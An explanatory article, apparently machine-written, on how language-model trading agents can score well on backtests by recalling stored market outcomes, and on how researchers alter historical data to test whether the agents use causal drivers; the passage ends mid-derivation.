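# Altering historical data to make AI agents rely on causes instead of remembered outcomes

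## Why success on past data can come from memory

A counterfactual history is a past record in which someone has altered chosen inputs, such as a company's earnings or the path of a share price, and kept the rest. Researchers have begun to show such records to AI agents that run on language models, mostly agents that trade shares. These researchers worry that a language model's training text usually covers the period on which developers test the agent. The agent can then do well because the model has already stored the outcome, which makes good results a poor guide to how it will perform next year. Researchers alter the record to try to make the stored outcome useless.

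### Agents, backtests and cutoffs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. Anything the model retains from that writing is stored in the weights.

An agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a trading agent as four connected parts. Perception takes in prices, company reports and news, memory keeps notes on earlier trades, reasoning uses both to make a decision, and execution places the order. "Memory" in this sense is a store that developers can open and wipe. The problem starts with what the model remembers in its weights, which developers can't open and wipe in the same way.

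A backtest is a trial of a strategy or agent on past data, as if the period were unfolding now. The tester picks a start date, provides only the information available that morning, records the decision, and moves on to the next day. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking about events that are still open and waiting for the answers, which can take months or years. Backtests are attractive because they give a score the same afternoon.

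For trading, that score is often the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* writes it as S = (r − r_f) / σ, where r is the portfolio's return, r_f the risk-free return and σ the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that averages 10% a year, with a risk-free rate of 4% and a volatility of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Foreknowledge inflates the ratio because an agent that sits out the bad days raises its average return and lowers its volatility.

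A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many trading agents use, has a stated cutoff of October 2023, so its training text covers the period of a 2022 backtest but not that of a 2024 trial. Stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish them to tell users where a model becomes unreliable, which requires less precision than a test meant to rule out memory. The date may describe only the main training run and ignore data that the developer collected later, and a chatbot's standing instructions can also mention recent events. The model's release date is a firmer limit, provided that nobody updates those instructions afterwards.

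### One decision, two routes

On 25 May 2022 the chip-maker NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $8.29 billion, up 46% on the year before. Its data-centre business had grown by 83% and its gaming business by 31%, and the company expected revenue of $8.10 billion in the following quarter. Suppose a tester gives these figures to an agent built on GPT-4o, along with the company's name, the date and recent share prices, and the agent answers "buy".

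A model shown NVIDIA's earnings from May 2022 could answer "buy" by reasoning from the figures. Growth is fast, especially in the data-centre business, and the slight dip in the outlook does not outweigh it. But the model could also give that answer from memory. If its training cutoff is October 2023, it was trained on many articles about what NVIDIA's shares did next, including their surge in 2023 as demand for AI chips took off. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on trading agents, argues that such after-the-fact accounts teach a model that prices moved without teaching it why. The company's name and the date would then be enough to produce "buy", whatever the earnings were.

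Revenue and outlook are causal drivers here, meaning that changing them would change the outcome or its odds. The name and the date are identifiers, which let a model recall what happened next. Recall means answering from an outcome stored in the model's weights instead of from the inputs supplied. Some inputs are both drivers and identifiers. For example, revenue of exactly $8.29 billion affects the share price and also identifies one quarter of one company.

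Nobody can tell from the unaltered record whether an agent remembered the outcome or reasoned from causes, because either way it decides to buy and earns the same return. The agent's written reasons do not resolve the ambiguity, since a model can produce a fluent paragraph about data-centre growth in either case. A longer backtest only adds more days with the same ambiguity.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) formalize this argument in *The Memorization Problem*. Here θ denotes the finished model's weights, and θₜ denotes the weights that the same training would have produced from text available up to day t. For a task Q set on day t, the researcher wants the answer f(θₜ, Q) but can only observe f(θ, Q). Adding an instruction P, such as "use only data before 2010", changes the observed quantity to f(θ, Q, P) but leaves the weights at θ. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no set of such instructions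 lets the researcher recover f(θₜ, Q), because any output could come from a model that obeyed the instruction or from one that retrieved the outcome anyway.

A wrong forecast is as hard to interpret as a right one. It may be a genuine forecasting error, or the model may be imitating what forecasters of the time believed. In the strongest version of the result, which assumes nothing about how the model works, the constrained outputs carry no information about the wanted forecast. A researcher willing to make some assumptions could learn more, but would have to defend them with evidence other than a high score.

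Recall can also be subtler than reciting a price. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of judging the sentiment of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might label it optimistic, while one whose training text includes the crash of 2008 might label it negative, even though the article contains no later information. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether an analyst's answer would differ if the analyst knew what came next. By that rule, counting the words in a 2007 earnings call is safe, but listing its "risks" is not, because hindsight affects which worries look like risks.

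### Faults that look alike from outside

Look-ahead bias is the inflation of a backtest's results by information that was not available at the time. Recall is one form of it. Another, which analysts knew about long before language models, is future data in the inputs. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest of 1999 can use earnings figures that no investor had then.

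Web search can also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. Site owners edit pages without changing the publication date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. These leaks have to be fixed in the data, by using archived copies and sources with reliable dates.

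Removing later information from a model's inputs does not remove what the model has stored in its weights. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls the remaining problem "parametric look-ahead bias", since weights are also called parameters. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) defines a leak as a claim in a model's reasoning that the public could not have known until after the simulated forecast date. This definition covers leaks from both documents and weights, so finding a leak does not show which of the two it came from.

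Overfitting can produce a good backtest without any knowledge of the future. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (2016), define it as developing a strategy by trying many variations on the same historical dataset. If a developer tests 1,000 unrelated, worthless trading rules on one year of prices, their Sharpe ratios will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so the best will typically reach about 3 by luck. A developer who reports only that rule is showing an outstanding backtest for a worthless strategy. The same group complained in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried.

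All of these faults produce excellent results on old data and poor results on new data. A collapse in performance after the training cutoff could therefore come from recall, overfitting, or a change in the market.

Altering historical data addresses the problem of agents recalling past outcomes. It does not correct false records, such as Enron's reported earnings. If an article that reveals later events stays in the file with the altered figures, the test results are harder to interpret because the agent may be relying on the article. Altered data might help somewhat against overfitting, since a rule tuned to one price path can fail on a changed one, but a developer who tries enough rules can overfit the altered data too.

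*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that testing only on events after the cutoff removes the bias by construction, but that the available window is short for popular models, which limits statistical power. For example, if returns are independent from year to year, a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years before its average return is two standard errors above zero. The clean window also restarts when developers move to a model with a later cutoff.

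### Changing the past

The proposal is to alter historical data so that the remembered answer is no longer the right one, and see what the agent does. Li, Zeng and colleagues do this to NVIDIA's results of May 2022. They lower the figures, add comments such as "below expectations", and leave the share prices and technical indicators as they were. The last two rows below give the answers one would expect from each route.

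| | Real record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.29 billion | $7.64 billion |
| Data-centre revenue | $3.75 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Gaming revenue | $3.62 billion | $2.95 billion |
| Outlook for next quarter | $8.10 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Expected answer from the figures | Buy | Hold or sell |
| Expected answer from recall | Buy | Buy |

If an agent still answers "buy" on the altered record, that is some reason to think it relied on the company's name and the date rather than the figures. The evidence from one such case is weak, because revenue of $7.64 billion would still be about 35% above the year before, and a patient investor might buy on either record. The comparison is stronger across many cases and when the alterations are large enough that no sensible reader of the figures would keep the old answer. A test can also change the company's name and keep its figures,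 in which case the decision should normally stay the same.

Researchers use altered histories in three ways that are easy to confuse. One is testing, in which they run an agent on both the real and the altered record, without changing the agent, and measure how its decisions differ.

Selection keeps the candidate strategies whose decisions respond to the altered inputs. FactFin, which Li, Zeng and colleagues built, works this way. A language model writes trading strategies as code, and a search chooses among them. The paper describes this as compelling agents to learn causal drivers, but the learning consists of choosing among programs, and the language model's weights don't change.

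Training changes the model's weights. Developers add altered examples to the training data, each with the answer that fits the alteration, hoping the model will learn to rely on the causes. Supplying that answer is difficult in finance, because nobody knows what NVIDIA's shares would have done if its quarter had been weaker. A tester needs only a rougher judgement, that the case for buying has become worse.

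### Beyond trading

Any agent that developers build and test on historical data can also succeed by remembering outcomes. For this reason, *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a study of labour-market prediction, focuses on dates at or after the models' cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues include court rulings and professional basketball players' salaries among their forecasting tasks.

Suppose someone asks a model to predict, as of summer 2021, what a player will earn under his next contract. The model can work from his scoring, his age and the market for players, or it can recall the salary reported that autumn from its training data. If his scoring average is cut in half but his name is kept, and the forecast still matches his real salary, the model probably used his name to recall the figure.

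Recall can help more with some tasks than with others. Zhang and colleagues expect it to matter most for share returns, which are hard to predict from anything known beforehand, and least for court rulings, where a forecaster can already infer a good deal from precedent, statute and the history of the case.

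## Evidence that language models recall past outcomes

Researchers have tested for recall in two ways without altering the historical record. They ask a model what happened without giving it any market data, or they compare an agent's returns on dates before and after its model's training cutoff. Direct questions provide good evidence that models have memorized a lot of market history, but the evidence that agents' profits come from recalling it is much weaker.

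### Asking models what happened

In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe a quick check in which they asked GPT-5, without web search, how Apple's shares had moved in 2021. It answered correctly.

*Profit Mirage*, by Li, Zeng and colleagues, put 2,000 such questions to GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3, and averaged the three models' scores for each type of question. The audit, which the paper spells both FinLake-Bench and FinLeak-Bench, covers January 2022 to June 2023.

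| Type | Example and true answer | Full mark | Half mark | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | NVIDIA's closing price on 15 March 2022 ($229.73) | Within 1% | Within 3% | 85.37% |
| Market performance | The Dow Jones company that fell most on 5 January 2023 (Microsoft) | A share in the top or bottom 3% | A share in the top or bottom 5% | 89.83% |
| Trend | Amazon's shares in the four weeks from 1 April 2022 (down 11.91%) | Right direction and size | Right direction only | 90.23% |
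| Event impact | The effect of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse on technology shares (a fall, then a rebound) | Both effects | One effect | 92.94% |

The price questions give the most convincing evidence of recall. NVIDIA's shares closed between about $110 and $300 during 2022, so a model with only a general idea of the company would rarely guess a given day's closing price to within 3%. The trend questions are easier to guess. Guessing the direction at random earns a quarter of the marks on average, and a model that always answered "down" for 2022 would do better because the market fell that year. Event questions produced the highest score but are the weakest evidence of recall, since their wording reveals much of the answer; for example, anyone told that a bank has collapsed can guess that shares fell.

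Every question also concerns a date before GPT-4o's cutoff, so the audit has no comparison with later dates, whose outcomes the model could not know. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) reports that Lopez-Lira and colleagues made this comparison. They found that GPT-4o could give closing levels of the S&P 500 share index with an error below 1% for dates inside its training window, but its errors were far larger for later dates.

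Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without showing it any prices or news. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.55).

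Recall varied a lot between models. On the same 2022 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.24, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.06. A high score for one model is therefore a poor guide to what another has stored.

### Why chance is the wrong baseline

GPT-5.6 Luna named the right direction 75% of the time. Wang compares this with the 53% scored by always guessing the more common direction, rather than the 50% expected from a coin flip. These baselines are close here, but they can be much further apart.

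Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured how well models do when memory cannot help them. They gave the model only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first official estimate of US economic growth for that quarter was above or below an annual rate of 2%. The model's score for the quarter was based on how much more probable it made "above" than "below".

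They summarize the scores with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one strong quarter and one weak quarter at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the strong quarter the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the strong quarter and s₋ is the score of the weak one. A model that always ranks the strong quarter higher has an AUC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUC of about 0.5.

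A model that has never seen the outcomes can still have an AUC above 0.5. Suppose growth was above 2% in seven of ten quarters in one era and in five of ten in the next. If a model gives every quarter in the earlier era the same score and every quarter in the later era a slightly lower one, perhaps because of how people write about those years, its AUC is 0.60. The model has no information about any particular quarter, but it gives higher scores to the era in which strong growth was more common.

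To measure such habits, Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT, a family of small models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. When they sent every question to a version whose training text predated the answer, the AUC was 0.48. But the version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 across all 100 quarters, and about 0.59 on the 53 whose results came after its cutoff. Its training text could have included the other 47 results. A version with a 2019 cutoff scored 0.70 on results from after its cutoff, although that figure is based on only 21 quarters and has an interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

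Against this background, an AUC of 0.65 is little evidence of memory. Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them beat the memory-free version of ChronoGPT on the same questions by a statistically significant margin, even after correction for seven comparisons. Most of these models therefore seem to remember something, but their memory may be coarse. Within a single year, their scores were only 0.53 to 0.62, and too few years contain both strong and weak quarters to establish whether the models recall individual quarters or just which years were good.

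A similar probe failed. The researchers gave models the dates of interest rate changes by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and asked whether each was an increase or a cut. One set of memory-free models had an AUC of 0.79 on the 31 changes it could be asked about. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain this score, and they draw no conclusion from the probe. If they had compared their modern models only with 0.5, the AUC expected from chance, they would have reported the scores of 0.64 to 0.95 as recall.

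The same doubt applies to the trend and event questions in *Profit Mirage*, because nobody knows what a model with no memory of the outcomes would score on them. It hardly applies to the price questions, because a model with only a vague sense of the era will not produce an exact price such as $229.73.

Checking whether a model was trained on a document is also difficult. A common method measures the probability the model assigns to a text's least predictable words, which should be higher if the text was in its training data. Arunkumar and colleagues found that these scores mostly sorted Federal Reserve documents by era and type. They could also search the training text of one open model, OLMo-2, where they found matching passages for 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and for none released from 2023 onwards. The latest match dated from November 2022, a year before the model's stated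 cutoff. A model's training data may therefore contain very little about the period just before its stated cutoff.

### Training a model on the outcomes

Li, Zeng and colleagues also tried to create recall on purpose. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on news and prices for the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on data similar to the training data rose from 51.61% to 72.16% for Qwen and from 54.73% to 76.52% for Llama. On unseen data, it fell by 21.53% for Qwen and 18.06% for Llama.

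Those falls are relative to the starting accuracy, so a fall of 21.53% would take a model from 50% to about 39%. The test months, January to June 2022, lie inside the training period, so the improvement is on dates whose outcomes the researchers had just supplied. The paper also gives each model a "memory score" for how closely its predictions resemble the historical pattern (0.78 for Qwen and 0.81 for Llama), but an excellent forecaster would also get a high score.

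The experiment's one advantage over asking models questions is that the researchers controlled what the models saw. It shows that exposure to outcomes can raise a model's scores on a past period without improving its performance elsewhere. It does not measure how much this happens in ordinary training, where price histories are a tiny part of the text. Overfitting a small dataset would produce the same two results.

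### Comparing returns on either side of the cutoff

To test whether agents act on the outcomes their models have stored, Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published trading agents on shares from the NASDAQ-100 index. The agents were FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents, all using GPT-4o. One trial covered April to September 2021, well before the model's knowledge cutoff, and the other covered July to December 2024, well after it. The researchers chose these periods because the market had risen by almost the same amount in each, 13.79% and 13.35%.

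They measured the fall in each agent's results as

decay = (X_before − X_after) / X_before

where X is either the Sharpe ratio or the total return. Sharpe ratios fell by between 51.48% (QuantAgent) and 62.23% (FinCon). Total returns fell by between 50.18% (TradingAgents) and 71.85% (FinMem). Since the market had done equally well in both periods, Li, Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to memory.

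Benhenda repeated the comparison on the same dates with a different agent system and five large technology companies: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, NVIDIA and Tesla. He also ran simple trading rules that use no language model and so cannot draw on remembered outcomes. Momentum buys the shares that have recently done best, mean reversion buys those that have done worst, and the random strategy draws new portfolio weights every day. The moving-average rule holds a share while its 50-day average price is above its 100-day average. The last column below applies the *Profit Mirage* formula to his total returns.

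| Strategy | Return, 2021 period | Return, 2024 period | Change relative to buy-and-hold | Decay in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 25.3% | 24.8% | 0 | 2% |
| Momentum | 33.3% | 30.5% | −2.2 points | 8% |
| Mean reversion | 20.7% | 9.4% | −10.8 points | 55% |
| Random weights | 11.4% | 0.6% | −10.3 points | 95% |
| Moving-average rule | −2.5% | 6.9% | +9.9 points | Not meaningful |
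| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 21.3% | −17.2 points | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 28.8% | −15.3 points | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 46.1% | 23.7% | −21.8 points | 49% |

By the *Profit Mirage* measure, the mean-reversion rule decayed by 55% and the random strategy by 95%, both more than any of the three language models. A strategy with no memory can therefore produce a drop of 50% to 72% between these two periods.

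Relative to buy-and-hold, the language models' performance fell further than that of every simple rule, and Benhenda interprets this as look-ahead bias. A vendor's date-limited models, which he ran for comparison, barely changed. But the estimate of how much of the fall memory explains depends heavily on which simple rule is used as the control. For Llama 3.1 70B, subtracting the mean-reversion rule's change leaves a fall of about 4 points, while subtracting the moving-average rule's change leaves about 25.

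Some results also fit the memory explanation poorly. Benhenda argues that larger models lose more because they memorize better, yet the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost less than the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger Llama still beat buy-and-hold by 4 points in the period it could not remember. Benhenda describes the study as a proof of concept and calls for tests with more shares and at least four periods.

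### What else can cause a drop

Two periods with fairly similar market returns can favour quite different trading behaviour. Wang's benchmark replays several stretches of the US market, including 2020 and a rising market in 2026. An S&P 500 fund gained 17.2% in 2020 and 12.1% in 2026, but it lost a third of its value in 2020 before recovering, while its worst fall in 2026 was 8.9%. Two trading rules with no memory of past outcomes did much better in 2020 than in 2026. A rule that follows price trends gained 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026. A rule that buys shares when they pass their 20-day high gained 27.6% in 2020 and lost 6.5% in 2026.

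The choice of shares can also inflate returns in the earlier period. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, more than twice the index fund's gain, because the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk. Choosing famous shares therefore introduces some hindsight before the agent makes any decision.

Sharpe ratios from short trials are also noisy. If returns are independent from day to day, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years. That is about 1.4 for a six-month trial, and about 2 for the difference between two such trials. If an agent's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.9, the decay would be 55% but only about half a standard error. Running five agents helps less than five independent trials would, because they all traded in the same market on the same dates with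 the same underlying model.

Wang found similar uncertainty in practice. The 95% interval for a single run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide. Two runs that differed only in the random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Performance can drop even when the test period stays the same. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran FinMem on Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023, the window in which its developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68. With GPT-4o they got 0.40, which is 85% lower, although the window does not cross GPT-4o's cutoff. Earlier studies had left out details such as exact trading costs, which may explain part of the difference.

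Tests set entirely after a model's training cutoff are useful here because the model should have no memory of the period to rely on. Performance did not collapse in one such test, in which Chen and colleagues had 13 models trade 20 Dow Jones shares from March to June 2025, a window they chose to fall after the models' cutoffs. Holding the shares in equal amounts returned 0.4%. According to the paper's abstract, most models struggled to beat this, but in its results eight of the 13 did, by up to 2.1 percentage points, in a simulation without trading costs.

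The agents' results varied with the market, however. Every agent did worse than the passive portfolio when the market fell from January to April 2025, and better when it rose from May to August. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. If some models had seen the opening weeks of 2025 in training, memory should have helped them in the earlier period, but they lagged the passive portfolio then. Results also depended on the choice of shares. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost 4.6% when it traded five shares and gained 3.2% when it traded ten.

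*LiveTradeBench* (2025) found similar instability over 50 days of real-time trading. Models that did well in one market did not reliably do well in another, even though none of them could have known the outcomes in advance.

### Remembering without profiting

If agents do well in backtests because their models recall past outcomes, they should do well in any period the models' training data covers. Li, Kim and colleagues studied a much longer period than earlier studies had. Their backtesting framework, FINSABER, runs from 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that have since been delisted. They tested FinMem and FinAgent, two of the five agents in *Profit Mirage*, on models such as GPT-4o, whose training data could have covered most of those years.

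FinAgent and FinMem both did worse than buying and holding the shares. On randomly chosen S&P 500 companies, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 for buy-and-hold, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. An agent that recalled the crash could have sold its shares and waited. Li, Kim and colleagues point out that any leaked knowledge should have helped the agents, so it cannot explain why they did worse than buy-and-hold.

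Tesla was the only one of the four famous companies tested over the long period on which both agents had higher annual returns than buy-and-hold. This looks a little like recall, since few companies have attracted more commentary, but the difference was well within what chance would produce.

Wang tried to find out where agents' returns come from by regressing each run's daily returns on four factors: the overall market, company size, growth shares and momentum. "Beta" is how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. For example, an agent that keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash will lose only about half as much as the market in a bad year, without any skill. "Alpha" is the return left over after subtracting what the four exposures would have earned, and it is the usual measure of skill at picking shares.

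None of the 91 runs of six models had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, and exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The runs covered 2020 and 2022, both before every model's cutoff. Alpha has to be at least about 14% a year to be detectable in a single run, so modest skill or a modest benefit from memory could go undetected. The average over all the runs is more informative, and it suggests that the agents' choice of shares added nothing.

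In the same study that found GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well, Wang gave the model identical data with and without the companies' real names. The names did not improve its forecasts. In trading runs, real names and dates mainly led agents to hold more shares. Returns were 1.3 points higher on average, but alphas were not significant more often. Wang concludes that the model remembers the period but does not use that memory in this task, and he warns that other questions might lead it to do so.

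Arunkumar and colleagues had language models read Federal Reserve documents and used the readings to forecast current economic growth. Compared with a reader that had no memory of the outcomes, models that could know them produced forecast errors ranging from 3.4% lower to 0.9% higher. With 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only an improvement of about 9% to 13%, so it would have missed a small advantage from memory.

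## What altering the past can reveal in theory

A language model can store a past outcome without using it in a trade, so asking the model what happened shows only what it has stored. Researchers can learn more about what a decision depends on by changing the historical data the agent reads and checking whether the decision changes. A result can still have several explanations, and to choose between them, researchers need to specify which factors influence which others.

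### The two routes as a diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Here X stands for the drivers, such as earnings, Y for the outcome, Z for the identifiers and A for the agent's action.

There is an arrow from X to Y because better earnings tend to raise the share price, but there is none from Z to Y, since NVIDIA's shares would have moved in much the same way under another name. Z matters because the model's weights may hold a copy of Y, and the name and date point to that copy. The action A can depend on X, on the copy, or on both.

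*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives an example of Z acting alone. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose roughly 318%. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

Such a memory may or may not affect a forecast the model makes from a headline. The paper treats a forecast as the sum of what the text justifies and a contamination term of size γ × L, where L is how strongly the model remembers the outcome for that company and date, and γ is how far it applies remembered outcomes when it reads a text. If γ is zero, the forecast is uncontaminated however much the model remembers.

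The researchers found some evidence that γ is above zero when Llama reads news headlines. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the link between Llama's reading of a headline and the next day's return was stronger by about 32% of the usual effect. But models probably remember best the days that the press covered most, and headlines may simply be more informative on those days. The pattern disappeared after the training cutoff, which fits the memory explanation, but recall was almost zero by then, so there was little variation to test. Editing a case avoids the problem with press coverage because it changes only the name or the news in that case.

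### Interventions and counterfactuals

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), is the probability that Y is y when we observe that X is x. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the probability that Y would be y if someone set X to x. For example, a shop cannot learn from past sales figures alone what doubling a price would do, because earlier price rises happened under different conditions. A counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′), is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′.

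Suppose that a share's move, in per cent, is half the company's earnings surprise plus everything else that affected it:

Y = 0.5X + U

In one quarter the surprise was +4 and the share rose 5%, so U was 3. If the surprise had been −4 and U had stayed at 3, the share would still have risen, by −2 + 3 = 1%. The answer to an intervention question doesn't depend on what U was in that quarter. If U averages zero, setting the surprise to −4 gives an average move of −2%.

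*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) calls these steps abduction (working out U from what happened), action (replacing X) and prediction (recomputing Y). Without abduction, the question is about an intervention. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) likewise describes the standard counterfactual as one in which the real and imagined worlds share background conditions. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), a paper on AI agents, applies the same standard and allows an edit to replace only one equation.

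Most "counterfactual" market histories do not meet this standard. An editor lowers NVIDIA's earnings without working out what else was affecting the shares that quarter, and nobody knows the equation that would turn the new earnings into a new price. Strictly speaking, the editor has intervened on the agent's inputs.

A researcher can learn about an agent by running it on both the original and the edited file, whereas a doctor can never see how the same patient would have done both with and without a drug. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that the causal system in such a test is the predictor itself. The comparison is exact only if the agent always gives the same answer to the same file. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran FactFin and its rivals at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's answers partly random. Two runs on an identical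 file can then disagree, so researchers need repeated runs to tell the effect of an edit from noise.

### What each edit should do

An agent's decision should normally stay the same after an identifier edit, which changes Z and keeps X, but should follow the new evidence after a driver edit, which changes X and keeps Z. For text classifiers, Feder, Keith and colleagues call the same two checks "invariance tests" and "sensitivity tests".

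Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the first of these ideas an exact definition. Let W(z) be the file as it would have been if the identifier had been z and all else had been equal. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the identifier if

f(W(z)) = f(W(z′)) for every pair of identifiers z and z′.

An agent that always answers "hold" satisfies this definition. When Veitch and colleagues penalized a language classifier too heavily for depending on an irrelevant feature, it gave the same answer to every input. Passing an identifier edit is therefore no evidence that an agent uses the drivers.

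A driver edit exposes an agent that always holds, but an erratic agent can seem to pass. *Profit Mirage* uses prediction consistency (PC), the share of decisions that stay the same after the inputs change, and treats a lower PC as better. An agent that chose among "buy", "hold" and "sell" at random would have a PC of about 0.33, which would count as little reliance on memory. An agent that bought on bad earnings and sold on good ones could have an even lower PC. Like PC, the paper's two other measures, which track changes in confidence and in output probabilities, don't account for whether the new answer is right.

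| Agent | After an identifier edit | After a driver edit |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the figures | Same decision | Changes in the right direction |
| Recalls the outcome | May change | Same decision |
| Always holds | Same decision | Same decision |
| Chooses at random | Often changes | Often changes, in no consistent direction |
| Reads the figures backwards | Same decision | Changes in the wrong direction |

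Only the agent that follows the figures gives the right result in both columns. Real agents may mix these habits, and then the size of the edit matters. Suppose an agent buys whenever its total score is above zero, and it gives NVIDIA +2 for the earnings and +1 for a remembered rise. It still buys if the researcher either removes the name or makes the earnings neutral, even though it uses both sources. It sells only after a stronger edit that changes the earnings score to −2. Researchers should therefore look at the agent's probabilities as well as its decisions where they can.

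Changing a company's name should sometimes change an investment decision. The same growth rate may be worth more at a chip-maker than at a tobacco company, and an investor at the time would have known which business the company was in. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can lose information that would be useful everywhere, because it ignores any part of the input that the irrelevant feature affects. An identifier edit is easiest to interpret if the replacement company is in the same line of business.

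### Four quarters

The table below shows why ordinary historical data gives a learner no reason to use the drivers. Each quarter has its own identifier, and earnings predict the outcome correctly in three cases out of four.

| Identifier (Z) | Earnings (X) | Share price (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, spring | Good | Rose |
| Company B, summer | Good | Rose |
| Company C, autumn | Poor | Fell |
| Company D, winter | Good | Fell |

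A learner that looks up the identifier makes no mistakes on this table, while one that follows the earnings gets Company D wrong. Adding the earnings to the lookup does not reduce errors further, so a learner trying only to reduce its errors can ignore the earnings. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes the general point with a linear model, in which a learner cannot tell reliable features from spurious ones using unaltered examples.

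Attaching each pair of earnings and outcome, unchanged, to every identifier produces 16 rows. Each company then appears four times, twice with a rise and twice with a fall.

| Best rule using | Correct on the original 4 rows | Correct on the 16 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 4 | 8 |
| Earnings only | 3 | 12 |
| Both | 4 | 12 |

The identifier now predicts the outcome no better than chance, and it adds no information beyond what the earnings provide. The learner's accuracy on the original table falls from 100% to 75%, but the 75% might carry over to a new quarter, for which the lookup has no entry.

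Shuffling the names only once would not work, because each identifier would still appear in a single row and the learner could memorize the new table as easily as the old one. Renaming would also fail if X were an exact revenue figure instead of "good", because such a figure is itself an identifier.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, prove a general version of this result. Their example is a classifier that diagnoses patients from clinical notes and may learn to rely on each carer's writing style. They imagine rewriting every note in every carer's style while keeping the patient's real diagnosis. The best classifier on that enlarged dataset also has the best worst-case accuracy, however carers and diagnoses are later correlated. The proof assumes that the notes contain everything relevant to the diagnosis in a form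 that style does not affect.

The 16 rows need no invented outcomes, because each price move stays with the earnings that preceded it. Driver edits lack this advantage.

Careless driver edits can even strengthen the wrong habit. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, study a driver that determines the outcome (apart from random error) and a bystander that merely shares a hidden cause with the driver. If all the constants in their equations are 1, and someone adds noise with variance v to the driver, an ordinary regression gives these weights:

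driver: 3 / (3 + 2v)  bystander: v / (3 + 2v)

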